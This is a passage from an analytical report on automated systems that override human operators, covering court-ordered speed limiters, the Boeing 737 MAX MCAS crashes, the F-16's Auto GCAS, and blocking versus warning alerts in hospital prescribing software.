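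The alternatives to limiters are weak too. According to AAMVA's model law, about 75% of suspended drivers keep driving, and their cars have no limiter. The figure doesn't show how much they drive, and someone who ignores a suspension could also evade a limiter by borrowing a car without one. But a person with a limiter can legally drive to work, so they have less reason to break the rules. Hurd reports that offenders who can choose between a limiter and a commuting-only licence tend to pick the limiter.

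Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge who campaigns for the devices, asks what happens on the day a suspension ends. The same question applies to limiters. The UK drivers went back to their old speeds without the limiter, and GHSA says the improvement did not last in American trials with young drivers and repeat offenders either. A six-month order may therefore do little beyond slowing the driver for those six months, which is still worthwhile if the driver is dangerous enough.

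### How well the laws pick their drivers

The argument depends on identifying people who persistently ignore speed limits, and a single conviction is weak evidence of that. Virginia makes the limiter compulsory after one conviction for driving over 100 mph but optional for drivers with a long record of points. If the reason for enforcement is that drivers ignore advice, it makes more sense to require the limiter for those with long records. The harm a car can do at 100 mph is a separate reason to require it after one conviction.

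In June 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law that requires a speed limiter after two offences in a year, Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a qualifying offence as driving 26 mph or more over the limit. A bill that has passed New York's state senate would cover drivers with at least 16 speed-camera tickets in one year, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine.

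Washington DC is stricter. Drivers convicted once of aggravated reckless driving, which can mean going 30 mph over the speed limit, must use a limiter for a year, and a third conviction means three years. DC DMV's *ISA Program Frequently Asked Questions* explains that residents cannot serve out a licence revocation instead. The device has an emergency override, again with limits on time and speed.

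Washington State's law takes effect in 2029 and requires a device for 180 days. Maryland has a five-year pilot, which starts in October 2026 according to Boleman and October 2027 according to GHSA. Hurd lists Georgia among the states preparing a programme, but Boleman reports that its governor vetoed the bill.

### Results from New York City's fleet

The best American evidence on whether limiters work comes from city employees and school bus drivers, not offenders. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles with limiters to 270 similar vehicles without them. The device activated at 11 mph over the speed limit, and drivers could override it for 15 seconds at a time.

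The researchers counted only the time when a vehicle was going no slower than 5 mph below the limit, so that traffic jams would not make drivers look careful. The share of that time drivers spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%, from 3.17% before the limiters came on to 1.14% afterwards. In the vehicles without limiters, the share rose slightly, from 3.13% to 3.43%, so a general change in traffic does not explain the fall.

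A smaller group of 130 vehicles with a record of speeding is more relevant to Virginia. Their severe speeding fell by 49% in the month after installation. But there were no comparison vehicles for this group, and the city had picked most of them because of speeding alerts, so some would probably have sped less anyway after an unusually bad spell. Driving at 1 to 11 mph over the limit, where the device did not act, increased slightly.

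It is less clear how the drivers used their override. Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot, But Disabled Cap* (2023) reports hundreds of uses in the first four months of an earlier trial with 50 cars. That is at most about one use per car per week, which doesn't suggest that drivers routinely defeated the device. The count also doesn't show how many uses were justified.

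The trial measured speed, not injuries, and its drivers knew their employer was watching. The trial is still good evidence that a limiter prevents severe speeding while it is on, and the city has acted on that evidence. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Signs Executive Order to Make City Fleet Safer for Pedestrians* (2026) announced speed-limiting technology for all new non-emergency city vehicles.

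### Errors, fees and other drivers

New York's limiters also picked up wrong limits, mainly where roads run side by side or one above the other. Staff fixed this by geofencing, which means marking out areas on the map and setting the limit in each by hand. IIHS says fleets can generally correct such errors within as little as 24 hours, which is a fair reply to the objection that nobody can overrule a wrong limit. But a fleet has a manager who collects complaints and presses the supplier for a fix. An offender in Virginia has a 24-hour telephone line, which the law requires the supplier to run, but it doesn't help during the minutes when the car is slowing down.

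Correcting the map also does little to help when a weak signal makes the device place the car on the wrong road. Where two roads are too close to tell apart, the device could use the higher limit. Yahoodik and colleagues did much the same when they cleaned their speed data. Drivers could speed on the slower road, but only along those stretches, and nobody would be stuck at 35 mph on a highway.

Virginia's detailed rules are not ready. When the programme began, the state was relying on a guidance document (Virginia Regulatory Town Hall, *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program*, 2026). In late July, Virginia Register's *Notices of Intended Regulatory Action* (2026) announced plans for a regulation that would set standards for approving devices. AAMVA's model law would protect a state from liability for deaths and injuries caused by a malfunction. A state that adopts that clause has less incentive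 to properly test the devices it orders people to use.

The fees are high for a poor driver. VASAP charges $50 a month for monitoring, and suppliers can charge up to $100 for installation and $130 a month for the lease. Six months with one car could cost $1,180, and a second car could add $880. Some drivers would lose far more money if a suspension led to the loss of their job. Virginia has a fund for people whom a court or the agency finds indigent, but those who earn slightly too much for help may still drive illegally, which is the behaviour the programme is meant to replace.

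The hardest objection is that a limiter also restricts other people who drive the car. A husband or wife who has never had a ticket is also stuck at 35 mph when the device is wrong. The law requires devices to minimise inconvenience to other users, who lose only the ability to speed when the limit is right, but they still bear the risk of errors despite having done nothing to justify it. VASAP also holds the participant responsible for everything the device records, whoever was driving. A device that recognised the driver could exempt the rest of the family, but it would have to be hard to fool, or the offender could ask someone else to unlock the car.

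## Aircraft systems that overrule the pilot

A driver with a faulty speed limiter can usually pull over, but if an automatic system takes control from a pilot by mistake, the pilot has to regain it in the air. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people. On the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and has saved at least a dozen pilots. Neither system uses machine learning.

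### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and are mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow when the aircraft is in a tight turn or close to a stall. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. MCAS restored the heavier feel by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop.

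MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a high angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air). It could push the nose down for about nine seconds at a time. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

Airliners rarely fly at such steep angles, so MCAS should hardly ever have acted. This makes false activations a bigger problem than the sensor's reliability suggests. Suppose the aircraft needs a push on one flight in a million, and the sensor sticks at a high reading on one flight in 100,000. Ten out of every eleven activations would then be false, even though the sensor works on 99.999% of flights. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any system designed for a rare emergency.

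### How pilots could override it

MCAS was a form of overridable enforcement, and pilots had several ways to resist it. They could pull back on the column, but this moves only the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tail. Each time MCAS activated, it tilted the stabilizer by a further fixed amount from its current position, so repeated activations could tilt it too far for the elevator to counteract.

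Pilots could also move the stabilizer back with electric trim switches on the control wheel. This stopped MCAS immediately, but releasing the switches reset it. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Two cutout switches on the centre console disconnected the stabilizer's motor, which disabled both MCAS and the electric trim switches. The pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to correct a stabilizer that MCAS had already moved.

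### The Lion Air crash

*Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) describes a Lion Air 737 MAX flight on October 28, 2018, with a replacement sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. Somebody had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed the error when mechanics installed it. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, went off at once, along with airspeed and altitude warnings. After the flaps came up, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

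Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS, so the crew did not know what was happening. They eventually used the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and his help seems to have been crucial.

The next day the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with the same fault. MCAS activated repeatedly, and the aircraft soon crashed, killing all 189 people on board. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesian investigators, who concluded that the crew did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. A US congressional committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) similarly criticized Boeing for counting on pilots to handle failures of a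 system that most of them did not know existed.

The FAA concluded from the October 28 flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work out what was wrong and fix it with existing procedures. That was a lot to infer from one success with three pilots, especially when the next crew had failed. On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to add a revised procedure to their flight manuals, and the aircraft kept flying.

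### The Ethiopian Airlines crash

Ethiopian Airlines had added the procedure to its manual by the time flight 302 left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker activated and continued almost until the end of the flight.

The table tracks the stabilizer's setting from the first MCAS push, which came 76 seconds later. A setting of 4 units is neutral, and lower settings tilt the nose down. The times come from the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), and some of the settings come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019).

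| Seconds after the first push began | What happened | Stabilizer setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | MCAS pushes the nose down | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 14 | The captain trims up for about two seconds | About 2.3 |
| 22 | MCAS pushes again | Down to 0.4 |
| 28–37 | The captain trims up | Back to 2.3 |
| 38 | The crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 43 | MCAS commands a third push, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 107–116 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it isn't working | Little change |
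| 191 | The crew has restored power and trims up twice, briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 201 | MCAS pushes for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 224 | The recording ends | About 1 |

The crew recognised the problem and used the cutout switches within 40 seconds, while the stabilizer was still well below neutral. The switches worked, since the third command did not move the stabilizer. But the pilots then had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes to hold the nose up.

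The first officer could not turn the manual wheel because it took too much force, according to Aviation Safety Network. The force of the air on the tail grows roughly with the square of the speed, and it had nearly doubled as the aircraft accelerated from 267 knots at the first push to more than 360.

The FAA later required tests of the wheel, and Boeing used them to show that the wheel met the rules up to the maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Flight 302 had passed that speed about 25 seconds before the first officer tried the wheel, so the tests do not show that he could have turned it.

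Both pilots pulled together, but it was not enough, so they switched the motor back on. This was understandable because it restored their electric trim, but it also allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again. MCAS's last push dropped the nose by about eight degrees in 3.5 seconds, and the aircraft hit the ground at high speed, killing all 157 people on board.

The crew made mistakes. They left the engines near 94% power for most of the flight, which is why the aircraft went so fast. When they restored the electric trim, they used it only briefly, although the captain had earlier reversed most of a nose-down push by trimming up for nine seconds. But the bad sensor reading had also stopped valid commands from reaching the automatic throttle, and the pilots got no explicit alert about this.

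The pilots had many other alerts to deal with. The stick shaker warned that the aircraft was too slow, and later a clacker warned that it was too fast. The ground-proximity system sounded "don't sink", the displays showed an instruction to pull up, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Neither crashed aircraft had an indicator to alert pilots to a possible sensor failure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. The Ethiopian pilots first named the left sensor when they checked a warning about its heater, four minutes after the sensor failed and 50 seconds before the crash.

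### When an override is usable

A person can use an override only if they know it exists, can tell when they need it, and have the time and strength to operate it. The override must also leave them in a situation they can recover from. The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches but could not then correct the stabilizer by hand.

Pilots could formally override MCAS, but the override was close to useless on flight 302. Crews faced the faulty system on three known flights and recovered on one, with the help of an extra pilot. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would recover, but two failures are enough to reject a design that depends on every crew succeeding.

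The benefit of MCAS also looks small beside this risk. It made the control column heavier in conditions that airliners rarely enter, while a false activation could destroy the aircraft. Given that difference in harm, letting it overrule the pilot would be justified only if errors were extremely rare or easy to reverse.

### What changed before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, and lifted the order in November 2020. The main changes were:

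| Original problem | Change | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One faulty sensor can't start a push |
| Releasing the trim switches allowed another push | MCAS can activate only once until the angle of attack returns to normal | Pilots can undo a push without triggering another |
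| Repeated pushes could overpower the elevator | MCAS stops before the stabilizer moves too far | Pilots can control the aircraft with the column alone |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only with an optional display | The alert is standard | Pilots learn sooner that a sensor may be wrong |
| Pilots had too little information and training | Boeing added or revised eight procedures, and the FAA required special training | Pilots are more likely to recognise a failure |

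When the two sensors disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the software switches MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that this is acceptable because pilots do not need MCAS to fly the aircraft. Boeing and the FAA also tested stalls with and without MCAS and found that the aircraft's basic behaviour met the rules in both cases.

Comparing the sensors won't help if both give the same wrong reading, which is why the other limits matter. On flight 302, the first push ran for its full nine seconds, and the left reading stayed high until the end. With the single-activation rule alone, MCAS would not have pushed again, and the captain could have trimmed the nose up with his thumb switches. He would still have had to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds, but he could have controlled the aircraft.

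More generally, the FAA also asked that safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. An extra monitor now compares the flight control computers' commands and blocks any erroneous ones. Boeing's *737 Updates* says pilots can still override MCAS at any time, but the design no longer relies on them doing so within seconds.

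### Why the F-16 takes control

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may lose consciousness under high g-forces, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that warnings had already saved many lives. But a warning doesn't help a pilot who can't respond. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that any further large fall in accidents would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

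Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "2 recover!" as the student passed 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later. The instructor was making a third call when Auto GCAS began to pull the aircraft up, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The student was losing about 1,000 feet a second and would have hit the ground in less than nine seconds. The instructor's advice was correct and clear, but it had no effect on the unconscious student.

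### How it decides to act

Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion and compares that path with a stored map of ground heights. If a crash is imminent, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up. The F-16 needs only this manoeuvre because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb.

The designers ranked their goals in an order that may seem odd for a safety system:

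1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid hitting the ground.

To meet the first goal, the system switches itself off if, for example, it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, because it might otherwise pull an upside-down aircraft into the ground. To meet the second, it waits until a collision is imminent. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and for most of the dive a deliberate attack looks the same as an accident. Waiting lets the system distinguish them, because a pilot in control would normally have pulled out by then.

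Waiting leaves less room for error, and the system will sometimes do nothing when it could have helped. The FAA VAIL Project defends the ranking on the grounds that pilots turn off systems that constantly interfere. Unnecessary pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot, which is one of the problems the system is supposed to solve.

A pilot who is awake can cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick. This is much easier than the override on flight 302, since it needs one hand and little strength. The pilot also gets control back automatically once the danger has passed.

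### How well it works

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is a fairly safe judgement when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science reports two saves of unconscious pilots over Nevada within six months. In one, the system took over at about 2,600 feet.

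The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The FAA VAIL Project reports no such accidents in F-16s in the eight or more years after the system's installation. Even a 98% reduction would prevent almost three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, if the pattern of accidents stayed the same.

There is less evidence on errors. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. That is a good result, but even if the true failure rate were as high as 1 in 560 pull-ups, a test of this size would show no failures about 5% of the time. The tests also mainly show that the system can carry out a recovery, and provide less evidence on how often it starts one unnecessarily in normal service.

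No official count of false activations in service seems to be public. Fighter Sweep interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. Pilots would probably complain if it often took control needlessly, but a few interviews can't establish how often that happens.

### Why the two systems turned out so differently

The most important difference is what each system does to the aircraft when it activates by mistake. A false activation of Auto GCAS normally leaves the aircraft climbing with its wings level. This could be dangerous if another aircraft is just above, but it usually gives the pilot more height and time. MCAS pushed the nose down, often soon after takeoff when there was little height to lose, and left the stabilizer out of position after each push.

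Both systems were supposed to act only in rare conditions, but that restriction works only if the measurements used to detect those conditions are accurate. The original MCAS relied on one sensor and kept acting on its readings even when they differed by up to 59 degrees from those of the sensor on the other side. Auto GCAS combines several kinds of information and does nothing if it can't confirm that the information is reliable.

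The pilots also differed in whether they could act. A pilot who has lost consciousness can't follow a correct warning, so an advisory system would lose almost all of its value in the cases that matter most. The 737 pilots were awake and trying to save their aircraft, and the automation made this harder. The strong case for taking control from a pilot who can't act does not extend to one who can.

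The F-16's success may also be hard to copy in other aircraft. Slower aircraft with less power can't always climb over the terrain ahead, so the FAA VAIL Project's design chooses between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The project expects this to take only a little more processing time. But a wrong choice could turn a light aircraft towards the side of a valley, which can't happen in the F-16 because its system has only one manoeuvre.

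## Prescribing alerts that warn and alerts that block

A hospital computer that blocks a prescription by mistake leaves a sick patient without a drug, possibly for days, whereas the F-16's collision avoidance system usually puts the aircraft into a safe climb when it acts by mistake. Hospitals still have a reason to consider blocking, because doctors dismiss most of the warnings they see.

### How the software checks an order

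Hospital doctors typically order drugs on a computer, and the software checks each order against the patient's record and a long list of rules. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists what the rules can cover, including allergies, doses, laboratory results and drugs that interact badly. A typical rule shows an alert if a doctor orders drug B for a patient already taking drug A. This doesn't require machine learning, but it does require a complete record. A limit on the dose per kilogram can't be applied unless someone has entered the patient's weight. *Take action on the top five themes identified during ISMP consultations*, from the patient safety organisation ECRI, describes ordering systems that let staff skip entering the weight.

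A soft stop is usually a window that opens over the order. It describes the problem and may suggest another drug. The doctor can click a button or pick a reason from a list, and the order goes through. A hard stop doesn't give the doctor that option, and usually a pharmacist has to release the order. Some systems also have passive alerts, which appear on the screen without interrupting the doctor.

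Soft and hard stops have opposite effects when the doctor is distracted. If the doctor absent-mindedly presses Enter at a soft stop, a possibly dangerous order goes to the pharmacy, but if the doctor has to rush off in the middle of a hard stop, the patient goes without the drug.

### How often doctors dismiss alerts

About 6 to 8% of orders trigger an alert, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. The US government review cites 23 studies in which doctors dismissed 46 to 96% of drug alerts. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found that doctors dismissed almost 96% of more than 16,000 alerts.

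Some narrower alerts do better. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors dismissed it 59.6% of the time. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. These are sensible reasons, but picking "will review chart" from a list doesn't show that anyone reviewed the chart.

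*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, also from 2025, covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some common painkillers. Clinicians dismissed 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The dismissal rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, where many patients depend on these drugs.

The patient's history mattered even more. Clinicians dismissed 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% of the rest. They also dismissed 30% of the alerts for patients who break the drugs down most slowly, compared with 39% for those with a milder form of the problem. This looks more like judgement than automatic dismissal, although a patient who has tolerated a drug so far can still come to harm from it.

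### Justified and mistaken dismissals

A high dismissal rate doesn't show harm on its own, because many alerts are irrelevant. In 17 studies that the government review cites, the share of alerts that were clinically relevant ranged from 8% to 83%. If only 8% are relevant, a doctor who dismisses 92% of them may be making no mistakes. Turning those alerts into hard stops would block more than 11 acceptable orders for every bad one.

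Researchers have also reviewed individual dismissals and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending largely on the type of alert. Even when most dismissals are justified, doctors can be ignoring many real dangers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are right, and doctors dismiss 60 of those and 840 of the 900 wrong ones. Then 93% of their dismissals are justified, but they have ignored 60% of the real dangers. Neither this wrongful rejection rate nor the catch rate, which is the share of wrong alerts dismissed (also 93%), can be worked out from the overall dismissal rate of 90%.

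Few studies report enough to make this calculation. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether dismissals were appropriate. Only one had a working measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose a better measure, a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses after allowing for other causes.

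The painkiller study, though only a rough check, shows no sign that clinicians became less attentive over time. They dismissed 40% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024, and a slightly smaller share in between. Fatigue may still be a problem where false alarms are more common. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alerts can get doctors into the habit of dismissing them, so that they also overlook the correct ones.

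The remedy depends on the cause. If doctors are tired of irrelevant alerts, the hospital should remove some of them. Ray and colleagues point out that if doctors underestimate a particular danger, explaining its severity may work better, and cutting alerts could remove some that patients need. Using the patient's record to tailor alerts can also help. The government review cites a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients, in which the system that tailored its alerts to each patient produced 93% fewer of them and was more accurate.

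### A randomised trial of blocking

Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a block meant to keep doctors at two Philadelphia hospitals from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, that this was one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", so the block had a better basis than most.

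In a trial that began in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them trainee doctors, to the block or to usual practice. Under usual practice, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who had ordered both drugs.

Clinicians in the group with the block saw a message that the order could not go through. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces its text. Clinicians ordering the antibiotic were to call the pharmacy if they thought the need was urgent. Those ordering warfarin were to stop the antibiotic, and the warfarin order would then go through.

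The researchers called this a nearly hard stop because clinicians could still bypass the computer by phoning a pharmacist, or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Entering that reason needed nobody's permission, so a clinician in a hurry could have done it falsely, but clinicians used it for only seven alerts.

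The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. The table also includes a companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), which tested a weaker measure to discourage prescribing warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers.

| Drugs ordered with warfarin | What the clinician got | Desired responses |
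|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Nearly hard stop | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Pharmacist's phone call | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Alert that required a response | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Passive alert | 154 of 560 (28%) |

Requiring clinicians to respond to an alert didn't help in one trial, while blocking the order had a large effect in the other. The trials involved different drugs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an extra click does little if the order can still go through.

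With the block, the share of clinicians who reordered the drug fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the block as 88% less likely to reorder it, but that figure is a reduction in the odds.

The ten-minute measure is also crude. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, 78 of the 83 reorders in the group with the block were for warfarin. Some of the clinicians who reordered it may have first stopped the antibiotic, as instructed in the alert window, and still counted as failures. But a pharmacist's call may often have come after the ten minutes were up, which would make usual practice look worse than it was. The block worked best in its first three months and then steadily lost some of its effect, although the two groups still differed at the end.

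### Four delayed treatments

The researchers checked every month for patients who couldn't get a drug they needed because of the block, and they found four in all. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, needed it to prevent an infection and did not get it. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

The drugs do interact, as the rule assumed, but these patients still needed them together. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wrote in an editorial published with the trial that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought going without it was a greater risk to these patients than the combination, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

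The clinicians could have phoned the pharmacy, but according to Strom, they probably got distracted partway through and never called. The alert's wording may have contributed to the warfarin delays, because it mentioned an exception for urgent need only when the clinician was ordering the antibiotic. In either case, the override depended on a busy person remembering to use it.

Accounts differ on whether the block harmed anyone. Penn Medicine stated that none of the four patients came to harm, but Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the block "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare. The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, lists "four adverse events encountered" as the reason for stopping.

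In the most detailed account, Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Most likely, four patients faced a serious extra risk and none suffered a detectable injury. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial because of that risk in February 2007, about a month early. The board had originally doubted whether it was ethical to withhold the block from the other group, because the block seemed so obviously likely to work.

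### What the trial cannot show

The trial did not count the bleeding that the block prevented, so it can't show whether the block did more good than harm. Because the monthly checks looked for delayed treatment, the board could see the four delays but not any bleeding. Strom and Schinnar explain that finding the benefit would have required reviewing the records of the patients who received both drugs.

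If clinicians with the block had responded like the other group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, not 111. By this rough calculation, the block changed the response to about 85 alerts. It also delayed treatment for four patients. On these figures, it did more good than harm unless a delay was more than 21 times as harmful as prescribing the drugs together.

But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients. If the block had the same effect per patient as per alert, it kept about 23 patients from getting both drugs, and the break-even multiple drops to about 6. Some of those 23 may also have been better off with both drugs. The risk of delay was not small either, at four of 52 patients, or one in 13.

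By 2010 the hospitals were relying on pharmacists' calls. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and Penn Medicine noted that the combination was sometimes appropriate, for example in patients with HIV. A phone call is less effective at stopping the combination, but the trial makes clear the advantage of having the pharmacist contact the doctor, which doesn't rely on the doctor remembering to call.

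### Evidence from other hospitals

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale published a systematic review of 32 studies of hard stops, which they defined broadly to include forms that a doctor must complete before continuing, as well as blocked drug orders. Hard stops improved what staff did in 88% of the studies that measured it, and improved outcomes in 79%. TechTarget reports the two percentages the other way round, and in its breakdown patients' health improved in only half of the studies that measured it. The evidence that hard stops change behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make patients healthier.

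Only four of the studies directly compared hard stops with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three, and in one of these they saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth study tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients. Both kinds of alert worked better than no alert, and neither did better than the other. Hospitals most need to know how often patients come to harm under each kind of alert, but no study compared this.

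Some staff also found ways around the hard stops. When one hospital's template for clinical notes forced doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy, some avoided the template, and they recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the block. In a third, doctors took the quickest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced contradictory records.

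Entering false information to get past a hard stop is worse than overriding a soft stop. Dismissing a soft stop leaves an accurate record of the order and the disagreement, but a false weight or diagnosis may mislead the next doctor and cause errors in every other rule that uses it. A hospital that sees few overrides after introducing a hard stop therefore can't assume that staff agree with it.

Staff accepted the alerts more readily where the hospital had involved them in the design, tested several versions and responded quickly to complaints. In one study, the researchers thought staff had accepted the hard stops because they seldom saw them.

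Later work has not filled the gap in the evidence. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt the doctor. It still cites the Philadelphia delays as a warning about blocking. The 2025 studies of blood pressure and painkiller alerts tested only alerts that doctors could dismiss, so they don't show whether blocking would have been safer.

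Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman (2017), in *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, studied a children's intensive care unit that introduced tiered dose alerts, combining soft stops, which warn, with hard stops, which block. After the change, the number of alerts rose and prescribing errors fell. This supports using soft stops for doubtful doses and hard stops for extreme ones. But a before-and-after study can't rule out other causes for the drop in errors, such as new staff or training.

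### Orders that are worth blocking

Hard stops are most justified for orders that are almost always wrong and can kill. *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, a 2013 article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US charity, describes a death that a hard stop could have prevented. A doctor ordered 375 mg of the antifungal drug amphotericin B for a patient weighing 75 kg. That is 5 mg per kg, a suitable dose for a fat-based version of the drug, but the doctor had selected the conventional version, whose maximum dose is 1.5 mg per kg.

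A soft-stop alert prompted the doctor to check the dose, but the doctor dismissed it by pressing Enter. The pharmacist misread the order as the lipid-based version of the drug, and the nurse didn't know that the two versions had different doses, so neither caught the error. The patient had a cardiac arrest within three hours and died.

A hard stop would have done little harm here, even if the patient urgently needed treatment, because the doctor could have ordered the other version at the same dose or the conventional version at a lower dose. But in Philadelphia, some patients needed exactly what the computer had blocked.

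Methotrexate is another good candidate for a blocking alert. Some cancer patients take it daily, but patients with other conditions, such as arthritis, normally take it once a week. If someone enters "daily" by mistake, the dose can be fatal. ISMP cites a study that found 25 deaths and 48 other serious outcomes from methotrexate errors over four years, many of them due to daily dosing. In a more recent case, a pharmacist entered a weekly dose as daily for a 19-month-old, who took it for seven days before the prescriber noticed.

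In its advice to hospitals for 2024–2025, ISMP recommends a hard stop on every daily order for oral methotrexate until someone verifies that the patient has a suitable cancer diagnosis. This works because the diagnosis alone separates nearly all the right orders from the wrong ones. Whether a patient on warfarin needs a particular antibiotic depends instead on several factors, including the infection, the alternatives and the risk of bleeding.

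Strom takes a similar view despite his trial. He told Reuters Health that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

ISMP argues that for such drugs the danger of a fatal error far outweighs that of a slight delay. This is convincing for a tenfold overdose, but ISMP's evidence comes from reports of medication errors, which are a good source on deaths that a block would have prevented but a poor one on harm from treatment that a block delayed. A hospital that relied on these reports alone would probably block too many orders.

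### Making a block safer

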